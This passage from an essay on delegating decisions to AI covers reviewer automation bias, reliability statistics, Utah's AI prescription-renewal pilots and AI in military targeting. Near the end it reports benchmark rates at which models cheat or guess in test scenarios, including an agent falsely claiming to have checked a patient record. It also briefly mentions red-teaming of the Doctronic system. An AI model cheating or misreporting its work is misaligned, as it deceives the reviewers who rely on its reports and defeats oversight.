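In the last block, where every output was wrong, the participants were right 58% of the time. This is a direct measurement of *c*, close to the 60% in the table above. But with only two possible answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterward that the system had become less reliable, and just 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

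The task took place in a laboratory without patients, and few hospital systems would fail so quickly. But a slower failure would probably be even harder to notice. The finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on doctors to detect a malfunction rather than an occasional mistake.

Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at one US health system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by a new AI tool in the first year after its introduction, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell which, although patient death rates stayed about the same.

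*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI. The notes of doctors who received the chatbot's reports were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the AI, but the result would be the same if they had ignored the reports when making their decisions.

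### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer's *c* can also decline over the years if using AI erodes their skills. With *w* still at 4%, a fall in *c* from 60% to 30% would raise the break-even error rate from 6.25% to about 12%.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) examines the study by Budzyń and colleagues that opponents of human review cite most often. Four Polish centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

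A drop of 6 percentage points is large, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in sex ratio and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as they could. They did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months.

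A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each procedure.

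The Norwegian data are consistent with a modest loss of skill among the experienced doctors, but they make a loss as large as the Polish study's unlikely. The comparison is inexact because the two studies counted different growths and used different products. Neither lasted long enough to show how well doctors can check an AI system after ten years of relying on it, which is the question that matters most for delegation. The studies also provide no evidence about doctors who learn the job with AI from the start and never acquire the skill.

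### Why reviewers miss errors

A good system rarely makes errors, and people are bad at watching for rare events. A doctor who approves 100 prescription renewals a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see a wrong one about every ten working days. The rest of the time, the doctor gets the same result whether or not they check carefully.

Reviewers may also have little time for each decision. A doctor who approves 200 recommendations in a four-hour afternoon has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the record. Security analysts face similar pressure when alerts arrive faster than they can investigate them.

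Many reviewers also have no independent information. If a finance manager sees only an AI agent's summary of the case for paying an invoice, the manager can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it is true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. Agents make verification harder because they take many steps before anyone sees a result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the outputs, and that they need to supervise agents during the work.

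Reviewers may have reason to agree with an AI even when they doubt it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that a doctor might think it less risky to follow the AI than to overrule it, make a mistake and have to defend the decision.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such problems are hard to eliminate through design. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify. The operator must do the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, and watch for failures. Taking over from a failing machine requires more skill than running a plant on a normal day, but an operator who seldom runs the plant by hand gets less practice.

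Her argument applies closely to prescription renewals at A2. The software handles the easy work of matching drugs to guidelines, and the doctor has to notice the one patient in a thousand for whom the guideline is wrong.

### When oversight rules protect the system

Requiring human review can do harm if reviewers often fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot provide the protection such policies assume. He says the policies give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed algorithms and reduce the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for the harm those algorithms do.

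*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw a model's score did not make more accurate decisions, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew. An agency could have cited those people as its safeguard against a biased model.

Green's criticism applies to oversight that nobody has tested. It gives less reason to drop a review requirement when a hospital has measured its reviewers and knows that they prevent more harm than they cause. It also suggests that anyone who proposes human review as a safeguard should have to show that it works, just as a developer has to show that the software works. A vendor whose system is too unreliable to act alone should not get it approved merely by adding a step where a doctor signs off on its output.

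### Designs that may work better

Having the doctor commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias, but the results so far are disappointing. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment worked this way. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that specialists who made their own diagnosis first then converged strongly on the AI's.

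The weakness may be that the doctor gets to revise the answer. An alternative is to leave both judgments unchanged and combine them by a fixed rule, or to send disagreements to someone else. Berger and colleagues note that people and AI reliably do better together when researchers combine their independent answers statistically. In one such study, described in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Zöller and colleagues merged diagnoses from clinicians and language models, and the merged diagnoses outperformed those of either group alone.

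In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study with real patients, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone. It also took more human work, so it suits decisions where missing a case would do serious harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a language model that sees the doctor's opinion first tends to follow it, so the AI should also assess each case without seeing that opinion.

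Selective referral, in which a person reviews only the cases the AI is unsure about, saves work and can reduce errors. Suppose an AI system with a 5% error rate handles 1,000 cases. It is confident in 800 and gets 8 of them wrong, and it is unsure in the other 200 and gets 42 wrong. Without review, there would be 50 errors. If the reviewer from the table, who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 4% of correct outputs, read all 1,000 cases, there would be 58. If the same reviewer read only the 200 unsure cases, there would be about 31 in total, because the reviewer would no longer overturn correct outputs among the 800 confident cases, which contained few errors to correct.

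In the large Swedish mammography trial, AI sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Radiologists with AI found about 30% more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this approach cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, although chance could explain that difference. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial supports concentrating human attention where the risk is higher but provides little evidence about removing it elsewhere.

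Some chest X-ray systems remove human review for some scans and refer only the rest to a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI handled about 42% of scans by itself on average and caught 97.8% of abnormal scans. If 100 out of 1,000 patients had something wrong, the AI would miss about two of them, and no radiologist would see those two scans. The main danger of this selective referral is that it offers no protection against errors the AI makes with confidence. It also leaves radiologists with only hard cases, which is tiring and, by Bainbridge's reasoning, gives them little routine practice to keep up their skills.

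Sampled audits can find some of those confident errors. A reviewer who reads 20 randomly chosen cases a day can spend much longer on each than one who must approve 200. An audit comes too late for most patients, so it suits decisions that someone can still reverse. A hospital can also test its reviewers by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to their normal work, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. If the reviewers catch 60% of 200 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 53% and 67%. When reviewers reject fewer outputs each year, as with the lung scans, planted errors would also help show whether they are learning or becoming complacent.

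Showing reviewers where to look may also help. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings surely explain part of the gain, so software might be able to use disagreement among the models to refer cases directly.

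### A trial that would settle the matter

Most experiments on review last about an hour and plant far more errors than a working system would make. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which surveyed 140 studies, found that the studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes. A trial comparing AI alone, doctors alone and both together would fill part of that gap. To settle the dispute about review, the trial would also have to compare kinds of review and run long enough for reviewers to become bored, rushed and trusting.

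Prescription renewals would be a good place to start, because they are numerous and a doctor can usually correct a mistake. Clinics could randomly assign eligible patients to one of four arrangements:

1. The AI system renews the prescription alone, within a written scope of practice.
2. A doctor approves every renewal, at a normal pace of work.
3. The system refers the cases it is unsure about and renews the rest.
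4. A doctor handles the renewal without AI.

The same version of the software should run in the first three groups. In the second and third, the researchers should record both its original output and the final decision, and experts who don't know which is which should judge them. Those judgments would give *e*, *c* and *w* for real work. The main measure should be harm to patients over at least a year, with serious harm counted separately. An independent board would need the power to stop any arrangement that was clearly hurting people. Reviewers change as they get used to a system, so the analysis should track them over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses this problem.

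The trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 12,500 renewals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 5.8% error rate. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000 would take nearly 80,000 per group. The trial would need even more renewals than this because those by the same doctor tend to be similar. A large health system could collect enough for a common drug, but probably not for a rare and dangerous treatment.

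If fewer patients were seriously harmed when a doctor approved every renewal, Emanuel and his co-authors would be wrong about this task, even if the software was accurate on average. If patients did at least as well with the AI alone, supporters of having a doctor approve every renewal could no longer defend it here as a safety measure and would have to argue from what patients are owed. If referring only some cases to a doctor worked best, the useful question would be which cases to refer.

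## How much evidence shows that a system is reliable enough

The number of successful cases to require before an AI system acts alone depends on how serious its worst errors are and how rarely they occur, neither of which can be determined from its average accuracy.

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two systems that renew prescriptions. In 10,000 renewals, the first makes 200 errors, all harmless, such as sending 30 days of pills instead of 90. The second makes 50 errors, but in 10 of them it renews a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding. The second system is more accurate (99.5% versus 98%) but much more dangerous.

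A trial of 250 cases would probably make the wrong system look better. On average, the first system would make five errors and the second about one, and there is a 78% chance that no dangerous errors would appear. The clinic should therefore count serious errors separately. If it finds none, it still needs to estimate how common they could be.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p* and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

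(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, but the test alone cannot show that.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100,000 cases |
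|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Showing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. One failure raises the number to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Hospitals don't ask a new doctor for 30,000 error-free cases because they know a lot about how doctors with the same training have performed. It is reasonable to ask more of a new AI system, which has no such predecessors and might treat 30,000 people in its first month. Evidence from an earlier version or a similar product can reduce the number of cases needed, but only if the systems are alike.

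### Flight software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI. An airliner's flight-control software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such low failure rates.

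They also rejected a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. Voting helps a lot if the versions fail independently. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and proving that a particular set doesn't would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to using a second AI model to check the first.

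When regulators approve flight software, they rely heavily on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. Nobody can yet inspect a language model in that way, but engineers can surround one with ordinary code that they can inspect. For example, if a rule blocks every drug outside an approved list, they can test that rule on every drug a pharmacy stocks.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organization RAND, applies a similar calculation to driverless cars. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

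Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. The 275 million mile figure applies only if nobody dies, and it is based on the human death rate on all American roads, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities. Waymo's miles also span several years of software changes. Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to collect those miles, so much of the evidence about rare harm came too late to inform the decision to put them there.

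### What the rule of three assumes

The rule assumes that someone recognizes every failure. If reviewers recognize only a share *d* of failures, the upper bound becomes

3 / (*n* × *d*)

With reviewers who recognize 60% of failures, 250 apparently clean cases allow a failure rate of 2% instead of 1.2%.

Each case must also add new information. If the danger is undetected kidney disease, three renewals for one patient all involve the same kidneys, so 250 prescriptions for 83 people are closer to 83 cases than to 250. The upper bound would then be about 3.6%.

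Later patients may differ from the ones in the test. The first people to try an online prescription service may be young, healthy and comfortable with technology, and their results are a poor guide to how well it works for 80-year-olds who take five drugs. A clinic that wanted the same upper bound for each of ten groups of patients would need ten times as many cases.

Updates cause a similar problem. Strictly speaking, the count of clean cases returns to zero whenever the developer changes the model. Rerunning old cases on the new version is worthwhile because it shows whether the update broke something that used to work, but it is less likely to uncover a new kind of fault that those cases don't test for.

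An adversary undermines the calculation more completely because the rule treats cases as random, whereas an attacker chooses them. Suppose a security system wrongly approves one login in a million. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw, but a criminal who discovered what triggers it could exploit it every time.

Finally, every copy of a system can share the same fault. If a system mishandles a combination of drugs that one patient in 50,000 takes, a test of 30,000 patients has a 55% chance of including nobody who takes it. Over ten million renewals, however, the system would make the same mistake for about 200 people. Fortune describes a milder example, in which California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several of them entered construction closures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but the problem occurred even after 270 million miles of driving.

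### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has published an unusual amount about its attempt to gather this kind of evidence in medicine. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the country to give AI a legal role in such decisions.

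Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for renewing prescriptions with Doctronic's AI system. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and under it the state waived some of its rules on professional conduct. A patient verifies their identity and photographs the label on their medication. The system checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the treatment is working. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

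Human review decreases in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and physicians review all of them afterward.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The system is at A2 in phase one and reaches A3 in phase two. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing score.

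To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of its AI in 500 urgent care visits by video. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and no "clinical hallucinations" occurred. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. By the rule of three, finding no hallucinations in 500 visits is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. The study also tested diagnosis and treatment rather than prescription renewal.

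The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 completed prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance. This is an improvement because 250 prescriptions mostly for cholesterol pills would provide little evidence about blood thinners.

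Evidence could still be thin for some drugs within a group. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger drug for preventing clots. If the state uses those classes, a group could advance on 250 prescriptions that were nearly all for aspirin. The new rule also counts prescriptions, while the agreement counted patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. The 250 prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people.

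### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

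The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They saw no need to suspend a pilot in which a physician still approved every renewal, and they invited the board to examine the data.

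That was a reasonable answer about patients in phase one, but it left open what evidence would justify phase two. The American College of Physicians addressed that question in a June letter, objecting to any plan for AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

### The first five months

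In May, Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one physician considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

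The table shows what those percentages would mean for 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| System recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| System recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| System referred the case, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| System referred the case, physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

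If the system had been working alone, all 22 renewals that neither physician supported would have gone to the pharmacy. These renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since a missing laboratory result may turn out to be normal.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals and their doubts were unrelated, about 99% of renewals would have at least one approval. The second physician also saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. The measure would be fairer if second physicians also reread a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

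Utah also told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the state's slides, *Healthcare AI*. The comparison is sensible because physicians often differ over the same case, but agreement does not establish that a renewal was safe. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem and the system did not ask, the reviewer could easily have made the same mistake as the AI.

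Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, the system would have recommended renewal in 144, and the first physicians' true rate of agreement could be from about 85% to 95%. Even if none of the 144 renewals had harmed anyone, a harm rate of 2% would still be plausible.

The results suggest that the system refers many of the cases it should and that its errors lean toward caution. An update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that after about three months neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the system's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. This evidence is enough to justify continuing a pilot in which physicians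 check every case, but it cannot show that serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. Showing that would take about 3,000 cases without serious harm.

The results also do not show that patients benefit. At three months, the office had anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages but no robust evidence, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

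### Missing records, attacks and adjustments

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concluded that nobody could yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because the people who choose to use the system may differ from other patients in unknown ways.

The office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but a full record might also show declining kidney function, a new pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but let them refuse both. A requirement would have excluded many of the people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

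The office defended this choice by arguing that the drug list already left out the medications for which a full record matters most. But in the same memo, it proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, from the list. It also proposed requiring current laboratory results for four other drugs on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots. These safeguards are sensible, but the need for them weakens the argument that the list had already dealt with the risk.

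An outside group also tried to make the pilot's system misbehave and reported potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that separate blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. That may be adequate for noncontrolled drugs, since someone who deceives the system will mostly endanger themselves, but it would not be adequate for a security system, which must be judged mainly on how it handles attackers. Utah now also asks applicants for a test version that its staff can attack and, for generative AI, a list of the company's own adversarial test cases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

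Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals physicians found too cautious. That could help patients, but it would change the system that produced the results. Suppose the tuned system approved all 87 of the overcautious referrals in the table, along with 10 of the 193 that needed a physician. More patients would get their drugs on time, but 10 more in every 1,000 would miss a review they needed. The five-month results could not show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

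In TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's office says it is not rushing to see the overcaution reduced.

### The newer pilots

Utah has since approved more systems. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions only for psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, that patients already take. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as narrower than Doctronic's pilot, with the same ban on controlled substances and a similar sequence of human review. In October 2026 the state announced three more systems. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review.

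Nolla Health's pilot goes furthest because its AI is allowed to start a treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults with mild or moderate acne can get a prescription for a cream or gel through an app. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The state's FAQ instead describes two physicians reviewing each prescription in the first stage and weekly reviews in the second. The other two pilots, August AI's prescription refills and Expect Fitness's pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by 8 October.

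A system that has no failures with 100 patients could still have a failure rate of up to 3%. That rate would be far too high for blood thinners, but it is more tolerable for acne creams, because the usual harm is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the product. The state has also excluded oral drugs, severe acne, and patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. These limits probably protect patients more than the review of 100 cases does. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but a system with that level of agreement could still make rare, serious errors.

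Before a pilot of this kind moves to its second stage, the state's FAQ requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" in hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the software block the prescription or refer the patient. This standard is much clearer than the one in Doctronic's agreement, but the total number of cases overstates the evidence on hard stops. If only 20 of 300 patients had a hard stop and the software caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be about 14%. The state could get better evidence by adding several hundred simulated patients who all have hard stops.

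More pilots also mean more chances for an unsafe system to pass by luck. Utah asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. If 40 systems each failed seriously in 1.2% of cases, about two of them would get through 250 cases without a serious failure.

Utah has begun to address some of these weaknesses. It has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that outside evaluators would be part of the October expansion. In the pilots that start new treatments, companies must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

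### How large each step can be

The rule of three can also help a regulator decide how quickly to expand a pilot. Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a serious failure and the next step will cover *m* more. At the highest plausible rate, that step would produce *m* × 3/*n* failures. A regulator who will accept no more than *k* failures at that rate should therefore limit the step to

*m* ≤ *k* × *n* / 3

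If *k* is 3, each step can be as large as all the clean cases before it, so the total can double each time. Starting from 250 cases, the total would pass 30,000 after seven doublings. A rarely used drug might never reach that many cases, while a common one could within a few years.

Under Doctronic's original agreement, 1,000 patients would follow the first 250, and up to 12 serious failures could occur among them. Prompt reviews could stop the pilot well before the twelfth failure. Phase three is a much larger step, because the agreement sets no limit on the number of patients and physicians review only 5–10% of renewals. At that rate, the company would have to process 300,000 to 600,000 renewals before physicians had reviewed 30,000. Monitoring after release, which the FDA is also considering for medical AI, can supply this evidence, but only slowly.

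### Guessing and cheating

Serious harm may be too rare to measure directly, but testers can measure more common behavior that could lead to it, just as crashes that injure people provide evidence sooner than fatal crashes do. A system working at A3 has to refer cases it cannot handle, so one useful measure is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, instead of declining to answer, on factual questions they can't answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

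The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a high rate does not always mean more wrong answers overall. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest will be wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that knows 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest will be wrong on about 7%, but it will leave more than half the questions for a person. The second model would be safer for setting doses but might be useless for sorting routine mail. A quiz is also a limited test of medical judgment because a system used in medicine can often look things up, so a hospital would need to measure guessing on its own cases.

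Cheating threatens the evidence itself more directly. If an agent claims to have checked a patient's record when it did not, its failures will look like successes to reviewers. The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

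These rates come from test scenarios, so they don't predict how often an agent would cheat in a clinic or a finance department, but the differences between models are still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, yet it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer correctly, so cheating and guessing need to be tested separately. The highest cheating rate was nearly 80 times the lowest, so a vendor that replaces the model inside its product could make the product much less trustworthy without changing anything its customers can see. A hospital or company that delegates decisions should therefore require notice when a vendor replaces the model.

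## Whether AI judgment holds up in security decisions

AI systems that make or inform security decisions face opponents who try to deceive them. Developers also cannot test these systems on many real crises, because confrontations between armed states are rare and differ greatly. During a crisis, the people in charge may have only minutes to act.

These difficulties affect three kinds of decision to different degrees. Engineers can test automated defenses, which shoot down missiles or isolate infected computers, fairly well because the task is narrow and recurs often. Choosing targets to attack is harder to check because nobody may ever learn that a target was wrong. Deciding whether to escalate a conflict is the hardest to test, and nearly all the evidence about how AI would do it comes from games.

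### Automated defense and the Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US air defense system that can track an object, classify it and fire an interceptor, automatically or after an operator approves. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for its radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

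The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but had only about a minute to do so. Its Patriot battery had no working data link to the wider air defense network, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

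The task force also counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, so a defense can spare 99.995% of friendly flights and still kill its own pilots. (Many of those flights never came near a Patriot, so the error rate per encounter was higher.)

Both sides of the debate can use this case. The software made the original mistake, and the crew approved it because they had little information that the software lacked. A working data link or a second sensor would probably have helped more than another person at the console.

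People can also misread correct output from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and reported that it was descending toward the ship, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. The crew shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

### Choosing targets

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six intelligence officers, said a sample check had found errors in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

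If the reported figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. Formally, a person approved each strike, which is A2. But Utah's draft law on medical AI would not count a review too rushed for the reviewer to judge the individual case, and 20 seconds seems far too short to judge whether someone is a militant.

Experts may not be a reliable standard for targeting decisions either. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. Each team had to set rules for a new AI weapon. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither significantly affected the experts' choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts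 to use the weapon for automated targeting, although all three models also preferred more strongly than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

An informal test of newer models also suggests that a model's decision to strike can depend on the nationality of the civilians it would kill. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, the writer Samuel Fitoussi (2026) asked several models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own side's civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but it struck 13 times when they were French and 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

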